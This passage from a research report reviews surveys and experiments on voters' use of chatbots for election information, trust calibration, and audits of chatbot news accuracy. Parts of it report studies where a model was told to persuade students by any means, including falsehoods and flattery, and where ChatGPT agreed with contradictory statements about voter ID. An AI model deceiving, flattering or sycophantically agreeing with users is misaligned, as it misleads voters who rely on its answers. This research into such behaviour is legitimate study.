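| AP-NORC | Jul–Aug 2026 | US adults | Gets information about the government from a chatbot daily | 11% |
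| AISI | 2024 | UK eligible voters | Sought information directly relevant to their vote | 13% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Feb 2026 | US adults | Uses chatbots for news | 13% |
| Change Research, in Caucus AI | May 2026 | US registered voters | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
| AP-NORC | Jul–Aug 2026 | US adults | Gets information about the government from a chatbot at least weekly | 22% |
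| Pew Research Center | Aug 2025 | US adults | Gets news from chatbots, even rarely | 25% |
| Verasight | Mar 2026 | US adults | Ticked at least one political use | 44% |

The American rows suggest that about a fifth of adults get information about politics or government from a chatbot in an ordinary week, and that fewer than a tenth had used one for the midterms by mid-October.

### People who only meant to search

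All these figures leave out most of the people who read AI search summaries. In the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten adults said they read them, three in ten said they did not, and 10 percent were not sure.

In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. If six in ten of them read the summaries, and every search produced one, about 37 percent of voters would get a machine-written answer about candidates from Google. This is an upper limit and is probably too high, because in February Google began replacing its summaries on election questions with plain links. Caucus AI notes that nobody outside Google knows how many political searches show a summary.

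British estimates are much higher when they include AI search. The survey that CSIS cites found 9 percent using chatbots for political information, while the one in five UK adults that Anchor Change reports for the Scottish election includes people who used an AI search service. The question behind the second figure probably covered the elections held across Britain that May, since only about one UK adult in twelve lives in Scotland and a fifth of the whole country is unlikely to have looked up a Scottish election.

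### Who asks, and how fast the number is growing

A small but growing share of people use chatbots for political information. AP-NORC found that 6 percent of respondents got information about the government from a chatbot daily in 2024, and 11 percent did in 2026. Each poll had only about a thousand respondents, but the margin of error on the change is about three points, so chance alone would rarely produce a five-point increase. General use has also grown. In February 2026, 44 percent of American adults used ChatGPT, up from 34 percent a year earlier. The earlier question asked whether people had *ever* used it, so the real growth may be larger than ten points.

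According to Caucus AI, 4 percent of US voters looked for political information online in 1996, 18 percent in 2000 and 29 percent in 2004. The use of chatbots for political information in 2026 is somewhere between the 1996 and 2000 levels, though the measures don't match exactly.

Younger people are more likely to ask chatbots about politics. In Pew's October survey, 11 percent of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4 percent of those 50 and over. In the Change Research poll, 21 percent of voters under 35 planned to do so, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. Voters of colour were more likely to plan on it than white voters, at 21 percent compared with 12 percent. Undecided voters were less likely to than committed voters, at 9 percent. They were also less likely to use every other source on the list, so they are probably less interested in politics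 rather than especially averse to AI.

Young adults had largely given up newspapers before ChatGPT existed, and in the same poll, 69 percent of voters under 35 expected to learn about candidates from social media. If chatbots are reducing the time these voters spend on any other source, it is more likely to be TikTok or Instagram than a local paper.

### Where people turn first

Pew asked Americans in 2018 and again in December 2025 where they go first for more information on a breaking news event. According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, the share who went first to their preferred news organisation fell from 54 to 36 percent, while search engines rose from 15 to 28 percent and social media from 9 to 19 percent. In 2025, 5 percent turned first to family, friends or acquaintances, and 1 percent to an AI chatbot. Even among adults under 50, only 2 percent went first to a chatbot.

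Pew warns against reading too much into the comparison because it changed the list of answers. The 2018 list included news aggregators such as Google News, which the 2025 list left out. The 2025 list added chatbots, "some other source" and an option for people who don't look for more information, and it named Google and Bing as examples of search engines. Some people who would have chosen Google News in 2018 may have picked "search engines" because they saw Google's name there, which would exaggerate the growth of search. The option for people who don't look may have drawn some respondents away from "my preferred news organisation", which sounds like a responsible answer.

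The share of people choosing news organisations fell 18 points between the two surveys, while the share choosing chatbots rose by one. Even if everyone who chose a chatbot would otherwise have chosen a newspaper or broadcaster, chatbots would account for only one of the 18 points. The surveys were seven years apart, so they can't show when the fall happened, and much of it may have come before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

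But the growth of search has become harder to interpret. In 2018 a search for breaking news returned a list of links, mostly to news organisations. By the end of 2025 it could return an AI summary that answered the question. So people who switched from a favourite newspaper to Google may now be getting news from AI without having chosen to. The survey can't distinguish them from people who searched and then clicked through to the newspaper.

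Chatbots also struggle with breaking news, because they have little to summarise until someone has reported it. They are probably better at checking claims, which 71 percent of Pew's election users reported using them for. When AP-NORC asked people where they go first to find out whether news about the midterms is true, 37 percent said an internet search, 8 percent national television news, 5 percent a friend or family member and 4 percent a chatbot.

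People might also be using news organisations less for reasons other than chatbots. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said they had at some point felt the need to limit what they read or watched about government and politics because of overload or fatigue. People who avoid political news for that reason would do so even if chatbots didn't exist. Some may now ask a chatbot an occasional question instead of watching an evening of cable news, but overload or fatigue would be the cause of that change.

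Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races lower down the ballot, which get little press coverage. A voter who asks Claude about a county commissioner may not be reading less news as a result, because there may be no article to read. Without the chatbot, that voter might have gone by the party label, skipped the race or asked a neighbour.

### Clicks and traffic

Records of what people do online don't depend on their memory. In the most useful study of this kind, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, Chapekis and Lieb (2025) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to share it with Pew. About 18 percent of their Google searches in March 2025 produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with a summary, against 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary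 in 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, against 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

The difference between 8 and 15 percent overstates the effect of the summaries, because Google showed them much more often for long searches, and especially for full questions, which often have a short answer that needs no further reading. Someone who types "how many senators does Utah have" is unlikely to click a link even without a summary. Google objected to the study on similar grounds. The data also covered all searches, with no separate figure for politics, and Google has changed its search page a good deal since then.

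The 1 percent figure is harder to dismiss, and it is far below what people report. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) surveyed people in six countries. Of those who had seen AI answers in search results, a third said they always or often clicked through to the sources. One study counted visits and the other counted people, but that difference cannot account for most of the gap. People probably remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't. If so, there is also reason to doubt chatbot users who say they check the sources of political answers.

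Chatbots send some readers to publishers. The web-analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT sent news sites about 25 million visits between January and May 2025, up from fewer than a million in the same months of 2024. The sites lost far more visits than that from ordinary search over the same year. Referral figures like these are good evidence that publishers are losing traffic, which pays for reporting. They are weaker evidence about what citizens know or read, since someone who reads a summary of an article might never have opened the article, and a three-second visit counts the same as a ten-minute one.

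### Political talk with friends and family

One concern is that people may talk to chatbots about politics instead of to friends and family. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent several hours one September evening going through his ballot with ChatGPT, weighing the candidates in each race against his own values. NPR points out that he could have had this conversation with a friend or relative. Nobody knows whether he would have, and he might just as easily have gone through the ballot alone or left half of it blank.

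Surveys provide little direct evidence on whether people are talking about politics with each other less. In the Change Research poll, 62 percent of registered voters expected to learn about candidates by talking with friends, family or colleagues, four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Political talk is therefore still common, but the poll can't show whether it is declining. In February, Gottfried and colleagues asked whether chatbots helped or hurt people's relationships, and the most common answer was neither. That doesn't settle the question, because people can talk about politics less without harming their relationships.

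The ways people use chatbots suggest that many conversations between people still take place. In the Verasight poll, 24 percent of adults said they used chatbots to check something they had seen online or heard from someone, and 8 percent to gather material for winning an argument with someone else. The question wording probably inflated both figures, but Pew also found that checking things heard elsewhere was one of the two most common uses. People who check what someone told them are following up on a conversation, and those gathering material for an argument are preparing for another.

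In the two-step flow model, opinion leaders pass on news and help people judge whether it is true. People still hear claims from acquaintances, but they may now be asking chatbots to check them. If so, friends could talk about politics as much as ever while checking one another less. Counting conversations would not detect this change. A survey would have to ask where people turn when they doubt a claim, as AP-NORC did, and repeat the question over several years.

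### Why one-off surveys cannot show displacement

A survey taken once can compare people who use chatbots with people who don't, but it can't show what the users would have done without them. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 adults, 80 ask chatbots about elections. Sixty of those 80 (75 percent) talk about politics with friends every week, as do 460 of the other 920 (50 percent). Chatbot use goes along with more political talk in this survey, but the 60 might have talked about politics just as often without chatbots.

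Now suppose that two years earlier, before the 80 started asking chatbots, 72 of them talked about politics every week, and that the other 920 have not changed. The chatbot users are still more likely to talk about politics every week, but 12 of them, a sixth of those who used to, have stopped. Chatbots may have displaced conversation among these users, though the survey suggested the opposite. It did so because people interested in politics both talk about it more and take up new sources sooner.

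Repeating the survey would not help much, because the share of people who talk about politics every week has fallen only from 53.2 to 52 percent, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of three or four points. As long as fewer than one adult in ten uses chatbots for elections, even a large effect on those users will barely change the national average. A flat trend in political talk or newspaper reading is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are not displacing other sources.

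A better method is to interview the same people before and after they start using chatbots, as Lazarsfeld did with voters in Erie County. Pew could do this because it draws its surveys from a standing panel whose members answer repeatedly. It could check whether people who took both the August 2025 and the October 2026 surveys, and started using chatbots in between, had dropped other sources. This method would identify the 12 people in the example, but it would not show why they had stopped. Some of them might have stopped discussing politics with their relatives after a quarrel, and only then turned to ChatGPT.

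To separate cause from effect, researchers need something that changes access to AI answers for reasons unrelated to the users' own lives. They can pay randomly chosen people to use a chatbot, or to stop using one, for a few months before an election, and have both groups record what they read and whom they talk to. Sometimes a government or company changes access instead. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for most of April 2023, and Google's switch from summaries to plain links on election questions in February 2026 changed what American searchers saw within days. Browsing records like those Pew collected in 2025, but from the weeks before and after Google's switch, would show whether people with questions about voting went back to clicking on official sites and newspapers.

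## How far people trust chatbot answers, and whether the trust tracks accuracy

About a fifth of American adults get political information from a chatbot in an ordinary week, but how much that matters depends on whether they believe it. If a chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling place, she may lose her vote unless she doubts the answer and takes two minutes to check it on the county's website.

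Surveys measure trust. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) starts from Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty. Experiments can also measure reliance, the decision to act on what the agent produces. People can tell a pollster that they distrust chatbots and then do what one suggests. Neither measure shows whether the chatbot was right. Trust is calibrated when people rely on correct answers and doubt wrong ones.

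### What people say

Few people say they trust chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of its 2026 *Digital News Report*, found that 20 percent of respondents worldwide trusted news from chatbots, while 37 percent trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44 percent among people who used chatbots for news and 17 percent among everyone else. In the UK, only 6 percent trusted chatbot answers, according to the trade publication Press Gazette.

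Americans were at least as sceptical before the 2024 presidential election. ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information* reported a poll of 1,019 adults that AP-NORC ran with the data organisation USAFacts in July and August 2024. About two-thirds had little or no confidence that chatbots and AI search results were reliable and factual. Only 8 percent thought chatbot answers were always or often based on facts, and 12 percent thought so of AI-assisted search. The Reuters survey asked different questions in different places, so its higher figure of 20 percent does not show that trust has grown.

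Jim Duggan of Huntsville, Alabama, one of the people in the ABC story, used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would not have asked it about the election. Many people probably also trust chatbots for some tasks but not others, a difference that a question about trust in "AI" would not measure.

Measured trust also depends on what a question compares AI with. In the May 2026 poll of registered voters by Change Research, 14 percent rated information from AI and from candidates as equally accurate. Caucus AI reports that 31 percent of voters under 35, and 37 percent of voters of colour, considered AI at least as accurate as the candidates. Rating AI this way does not imply much trust in it, since 56 percent of independents said that neither was accurate.

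### Why users trust chatbots more

People who use chatbots for news may trust them more than non-users do because the answers have served them well, or because those who already trusted chatbots were more likely to start using them.

The Reuters figures suggest that much of the trust in chatbot answers comes from something other than using them for news, such as using chatbots for homework or recipes, or hearing that they are clever. If about a tenth of people use chatbots for news each week, and 44 percent of them trust the answers, they account for only about 4 of the 20 percentage points of trust. The other 16 come from people who don't use chatbots for news.

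The Reuters Institute leans towards the second explanation. People often come across news on social media without looking for it, but asking a chatbot for news is a deliberate choice, so trust affects whether they do it. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* gives an R² of 0.81 between trust and use, meaning that differences in trust account statistically for 81 percent of the variation in use between countries. Trust and use are both high in Nigeria, Kenya and India, and both low in Germany, the UK and the US. This correlation doesn't show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust.

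The best test of the first explanation is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Psychology students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an "advisor", in fact GPT-4.5, and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and in the first four conversations this was the right answer every time for some students, half the time for others, and never for the rest.

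Students followed the adviser more as the conversations went on only when it had been right and the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation. Under those conditions, students who at first disagreed with the adviser switched to its answer 80 percent of the time in the first conversation and 95 percent of the time in the fourth. When the researchers revealed nothing, reliance started high and stayed about the same. People who get news from a chatbot seldom find out whether a given answer was right, so their experience probably adds little to the trust they start with. This favours the explanation that people who already trust chatbots are more likely to use them. However, the students were answering physics puzzles in one sitting, and people may also learn from months of use.

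Experience can also reduce trust. Media Confidential's *Pew Survey* (2025) reports that 59 percent of American adults under 30 who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, compared with 36 percent of those aged 65 and over. Younger adults may have seen more errors because they use chatbots more, or they may be better at spotting them. The survey does not show which explanation is right, and it did not check whether the news was wrong.

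### What a chatbot's verdict does to trust in a headline

In the Reuters survey, a third of people who use chatbots for news said they had asked one to judge how reliable a source was. Most of these chatbots present themselves as neutral, but Grok's owner has openly steered it away from views he regards as "woke", and other owners could do the same. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested whether people listen to a chatbot that doesn't share their politics.

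The researchers built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT 5.1. Each searched news sites on one side of politics, left or right, and was instructed to reflect that side's outlook. Both also cited fact-checking organisations such as Snopes where possible, and opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable. Participants saw example outlets for each chatbot, such as The Guardian for the left-leaning one and Fox News for the right-leaning one, but were not told that either had a slant. Most worked out which way each one leaned.

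The 705 participants, all US adults, rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then discussed each headline with a chatbot and rated it again. In the first study, 412 people used both chatbots, discussing four headlines with each. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust, in scale points.

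| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |

When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. Calling a false headline true raised trust by between a quarter and a half as much as calling a true one true, although false headlines started with less trust and had more room to rise. Participants therefore used some judgement of their own, but not enough to prevent mistaken fact-checks from reducing their trust in true headlines.

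Trust in true headlines rose slightly more when the chatbot's politics matched the participant's, but the effect was negligible. The chatbot's politics mattered more when a headline favoured the other side. For example, a liberal's trust in a true headline that was good for Republicans shifted less if the chatbot seemed far to the right than if it seemed moderate. This pattern appeared only for true headlines and only in the first study. In the second study, people could choose their chatbot, and 89 percent of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64 percent of conservatives the right-leaning one, which left few mismatches to compare.

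A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust as well. It lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first study but raised it by 0.19 in the second. Such a verdict from a chatbot may therefore leave people doubting something true.

No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, but being asked again can't explain why ratings moved toward the chatbot's verdict in both directions. A bigger weakness is that He and colleagues did not assign the wrong verdicts at random. These were the chatbots' own mistakes, and the headlines involved may have confused people too. Participants also gave their second ratings straight after the conversation, so the study did not measure what they believed a week later.

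The chatbots were right about 80 to 91 percent of the time, partly because the researchers had set them up for fact-checking. In an experiment that DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, an ordinary version of ChatGPT without web search labelled only 15 percent of true headlines as true, and it did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Today's chatbots do far better, but a fact-checker's effect on the public still depends on how often it is right.

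### Whether people notice wrong answers

Jones and colleagues found that people notice some errors when they know something about the subject. In the first conversation, about a question students had felt sure of, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 84 percent of the time when it was right and 57 percent when it was wrong. On the questions they had felt least sure about, this difference disappeared. Without feedback, students took the adviser's answer about 90 percent of the time, whether it had been right in all four earlier conversations or wrong in all four. Voters mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, such as where a county commissioner stands, so they are mostly in the position of the unsure students.

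In a third experiment, with 420 students, the adviser argued against the correct answer each student was most confident in. Students began 95 percent sure on average. Without feedback, 38 percent gave up the correct answer if the adviser had been right until then, and 48 percent did if it had always been wrong, a difference that chance could explain. With feedback, 67 percent gave it up if the adviser had been right until then, and 21 percent did if it had always been wrong. Students who received feedback had correctly learned that the first adviser was reliable, which made them much more likely to accept its one error.

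A voter whom a chatbot sends to the wrong polling place will find out on arrival, but one who gets a wrong account of a candidate's record may never find out, and may vote on it. The experiment is harsher than ordinary use because the researchers told the model to persuade by any means, including false information, while a normal chatbot isn't instructed to defend its mistakes. Still, a normal chatbot that repeats an error from a bad web page will often explain it just as fluently.

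Chat logs record more natural behavior. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines about 369,000 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. The conversations covered all sorts of topics and came from two public collections of chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The user asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer in 28.7 percent of cases, and carried on in the rest.

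The logs don't show whether the answers were right or whether users checked them elsewhere, so they don't establish that people accepted seven answers in ten without question. Biswas and Lin could see users checking a claim only when they went back to the chatbot that had made it. Another AI model labelled the logs, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its labels for checking and challenging, but nobody measured how many cases it missed.

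Whether people check a chatbot's answer also seems to depend more on the person than on how doubtful the answer is. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six factual multiple-choice questions, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a basic right. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question, and half of the answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages people opened. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked.

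Visiting ordinary websites did not make people more accurate either. The researchers had chosen questions on which the search results were misleading too, so this is only limited evidence against checking websites. An official page about a voting deadline should be easier to use. Knowing more about how chatbots work did help people reject wrong answers, but feeling familiar with the topic made them more likely to accept one.

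### Citations, tone and warnings

Companies can change how much people trust an answer without changing what it says. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults Google's AI answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, immigration and inflation. Everyone saw the same wording, but some saw it as an ordinary search result and others as AI output, with or without extras such as links.

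Adding reference links to chatbot answers raised trust just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were real. This worrying result is the best-known finding about citations, but it doesn't show that links make people believe false answers, because an answer with a bad link can still be true. To learn whether citations help people spot errors, researchers also need to vary whether the answers are correct.

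*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations in a chatbot for data analysis. Participants' trust tended to track accuracy better with citations than without any explanation: they rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. The citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Chatbots that answer news questions usually link to a whole article, and a reader has to open it and find the relevant sentence. Citations probably help only to the extent that people look at the evidence they point to. In the Biswas and Lin logs, 31.9 percent of answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 percent contained a written-out web address. The saved logs may have lost some of the links that users saw on screen, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

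When Li and Aral coloured the passages that a model was less certain about, people trusted the whole answer less. Trust still fell, but by less, when they also coloured the passages with high certainty. A company that wants people to trust its chatbot therefore has little reason to display uncertainty, even when doing so would be honest.

Telling people that the text came from AI also lowered trust, although this was the only result whose statistical significance changed when the researchers re-ran their analysis with shuffled assignments. But people can still be more likely to follow advice from AI than from humans. In the last of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, students followed AI advisers 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. The AI advisers may have argued better, but good arguments can still mislead students when the advice is wrong.

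A friendly tone also increases reliance, and the people it affects may not realise it. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with the chatbot when it was wrong, compared with those given a neutral one, though their overall accuracy was not significantly lower. Jones and colleagues found a similar pattern among students, with flattery the tactic most associated with success in persuading them. Undecided voters could therefore find a chatbot harder to doubt when it is pleasant to talk to.

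Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, but the evidence for them is poor. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment on three ways of reducing overreliance (accepting wrong answers). Each reduced it in some conditions, but generally none made people better at telling good advice from bad, and some participants grew more confident after a poor decision. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. The students who followed a consistently wrong adviser had also read an instruction to think critically because the adviser might not always be correct. The study had no comparison group without this warning, so it may have done some good, but it clearly wasn't enough.

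### Calibrated trust in numbers

In this invented example, three people each ask a chatbot 100 questions. The trusting person accepts 90% of the answers and the wary person accepts 60%, regardless of whether the answers are right. The discerning person accepts 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. The last column counts the good outcomes, in which the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

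| Chatbot is right on | Person | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | Trusting | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| 90 of 100 | Wary | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 58 |
| 90 of 100 | Discerning | 81 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 88 |
| 50 of 100 | Trusting | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | Wary | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 50 of 100 | Discerning | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 80 |
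| 30 of 100 | Trusting | 27 | 3 | 63 | 7 | 34 |
| 30 of 100 | Wary | 18 | 12 | 42 | 28 | 46 |
| 30 of 100 | Discerning | 27 | 3 | 21 | 49 | 76 |

The trusting person does better than the wary one when the chatbot is usually right, and worse when it is usually wrong. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, and someone accepts a share *t* of its answers without regard to whether they are right, the share of good outcomes is

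*pt* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*).

This rises with *t* when *p* is above one half, falls when *p* is below it, and doesn't change at exactly one half. Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot wrong half the time, and their results look like the middle rows. Participants whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between participants, had about 70 percent higher odds of a correct answer when the chatbot was right and about 30 percent lower odds when it was wrong. Over all six questions, trust made no significant difference. The researchers measured trust after the task, so the task may have affected it.

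Today's chatbots are right far more than half the time on most factual questions, so by this count most people would gain from trusting them more. Someone who accepted every answer in the first case would have 90 good outcomes, compared with 88 for the discerning person, but would also accept ten wrong answers instead of three. If accepting a wrong answer does even one and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the discerning person does better.

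Suppose that looking up a voting rule on an official site takes two minutes and always catches a chatbot's error. Checking is then worthwhile if the harm from acting on a wrong answer, measured in lost time and multiplied by the chance that the answer is wrong, exceeds two minutes. The States United Democracy Center found verifiable factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's election answers in autumn 2025 and in none by the following winter. At 8.2 percent, checking is worthwhile for any mistake worse than losing about 24 minutes, which includes most trips to the wrong polling place. If the true rate is now one in 200, the mistake has to be worse than losing nearly seven hours. A voter could then reasonably stop checking a polling place's opening hours, but most people who care about voting would still want to check the registration deadline.

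## Tests of chatbot answers about the news

Published estimates of how often chatbots' news answers are wrong run from about 5 percent to 90 percent. Most of the researchers tested the same few chatbots. Their estimates differ so much mainly because some scored single facts and others scored whole answers, and because they set different thresholds for what counts as a fault.

### The broadcasters' study

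*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions in 14 languages to ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. They graded more than 3,000 responses for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether the responses separated opinion from fact.

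Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31 percent, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. Counting minor problems too, 81 percent of the answers had a problem, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

Gemini did much worse than the other three chatbots included in the 45 percent average. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) gives the share of answers with a significant problem as 76 percent for Gemini, 37 percent for Copilot, 36 percent for ChatGPT and 30 percent for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average is about 34 percent. The EBU attributed Gemini's result largely to poor sourcing, so the result is more a measure of whether readers could trace its claims than of how often it got the news wrong.

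The BBC had run a smaller test on its own, published in February 2025, and found significant problems in 51 percent of answers. In the BBC's part of the later study, the figure was 37 percent, a large improvement for reports published eight months apart. These are the fairest figures to compare, because the EBU and BBC warn against comparing the first test with the combined result of all 22 broadcasters.

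The journalists knew the stories well, which made them good judges of accuracy. They also knew that they were grading a machine, and that the chatbots were summarising their employers' reporting, often without payment. These two facts may have made them stricter than they would have been with a colleague's summary.

### Same-day facts

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from a narrower test. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, the researchers used an AI model to write questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages. Each of the 2,100 questions asked for a specific detail, such as a figure or a place, and offered five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly 95.6 percent of the time, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent and GPT-5 85.0 percent. Without web search, the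 models the researchers retested got only 51 to 61 percent right.

The researchers repeated one day's questions without the five answer options, which people don't get when they ask about the news, and average accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 percent. Some of the errors are debatable. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the English sources that the models found gave 10 to 12 percent. The researchers marked the higher figure wrong, although the models had not invented it. A third of all errors came from relevant sources that gave different details.

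More worryingly, the models did worse when a question contained a small false detail, as it might if the person asking half remembered the story. Models that scored 88 to 96 percent on the accurate versions scored between 19 and 70 percent on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time.

### Forum AI and the 90 percent figure

The 90 percent estimate comes from Forum AI, the company whose test of election answers Bloomberg reported in May 2026. Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, founded it in 2025 with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a conference speaker page, describes Forum AI's customers as AI labs, businesses and government contractors. The company's experts include former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, former Republican House Speaker Kevin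 McCarthy and historian Niall Ferguson. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reports that some of the experts are paid and others own part of the company. Because Forum AI sells audits, it benefits when an audit finds serious faults, but it also wants the firms it grades as customers.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested recent versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 3,135 questions, using the developer interfaces with web search available. Nearly half the questions came from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics, and experts or AI models wrote the rest. Experts set the rules for judging the roughly 12,500 answers and labelled about 2,500 examples, and AI judges then applied the rules to every answer. Forum AI calls the answers "expert-judged", but the experts did not read most of them.

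To check facts, one AI model split each answer into separate claims and another looked for evidence on each. The table shows why the results seem so different depending on what one counts.

| Model | Claims per answer | Share of claims that were false | Answers with at least one false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 13.9 | 0.85% | 8.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 3.07% | 24.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 | 4.30% | 41.1% |
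| Grok 4.3 | 19.0 | 3.62% | 42.9% |

If each claim in an answer has the same chance *p* of being false, and one error doesn't make another more likely, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If errors were independent, about 53 percent of Claude's answers would contain at least one (1 − 0.957¹⁷). The actual figure is 41 percent because errors tend to occur in the same answers. The figure also depends on how many claims each answer makes, so a chatbot can lower it by writing less. Grok's claims were false less often than Claude's, but more of its answers contained an error because it made more claims in each.

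Nearly 36 percent of chatbot answers about elections contained a factual error, compared with about 30 percent of all answers. Grok's error rate on elections was nearly 52 percent, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Error rates were also higher for questions on breaking news (44 percent) than for those on lasting topics (26 percent), according to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*.

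Forum AI counted an election answer among the 90 percent that failed if it fell short on facts, neutrality or sources. Since 36 percent failed on facts, at least 54 percent failed only on neutrality or sources, which is 84 percent of the factually sound answers. Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, ran a headline that called the tools "wrong 90% of the time", which is a mistake because most election answers contained no false claim by Forum AI's count.

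The 90 percent figure for election answers is hard to reconcile with Forum AI's results across all topics. *Introducing NewsBench* defines a flawed answer as one with a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Across all topics, about 30 percent of answers had an error, just under 25 percent failed on neutrality and about 15 percent cited such an outlet. Even if no answer had more than one of these faults, the total would be only about 70 percent. Either election answers were much worse than the rest on bias and sources, or the 90 percent includes other faults. Bloomberg's report mentions "source selection", which could include the commercial websites that over 45 percent of answers cited. Neither Forum AI's announcement nor the technical paper breaks the figure down.

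In the factual part of the test, human experts often disagreed about whether a claim was false. Their agreement scored 0.39 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. For example, they could reasonably disagree about the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. The AI judge also flagged some claims as false that the experts had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these and found that 60 percent were real errors or at least debatable. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of all the claims the judge flagged were false or debatable, so the error rates are probably somewhat too high.

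The experts agreed much more on neutrality, at 0.72, probably because they had a detailed flowchart to follow. Forum AI keeps the full flowchart secret, so outsiders can't check whether they agree with its criteria. ChatGPT's answers leaned left about 16 times as often as right. The ratio was 13 to 1 for Claude and 5 to 1 for Gemini, while Grok's answers leaned right about 4 times as often as left. In one pair of prompts, the researchers asserted that voter ID laws protect democracy and then that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with each statement, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini engaged with both statements without taking a side.

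The published scores only weakly support Forum AI's "sharpest" finding, that the best-cited answers were the most likely to hide factual errors. They cover just four models. Claude had the best sources and many errors, which fits the finding, but Grok had the worst sources and the most answers with errors. The source score also depends only on the type of outlet, such as an academic journal or a shop, and on whether a state controls it. Forum AI plans to deduct points for invented sources in a later version, but for now an answer can score well by citing an article that doesn't exist.

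### What goes wrong in the answers

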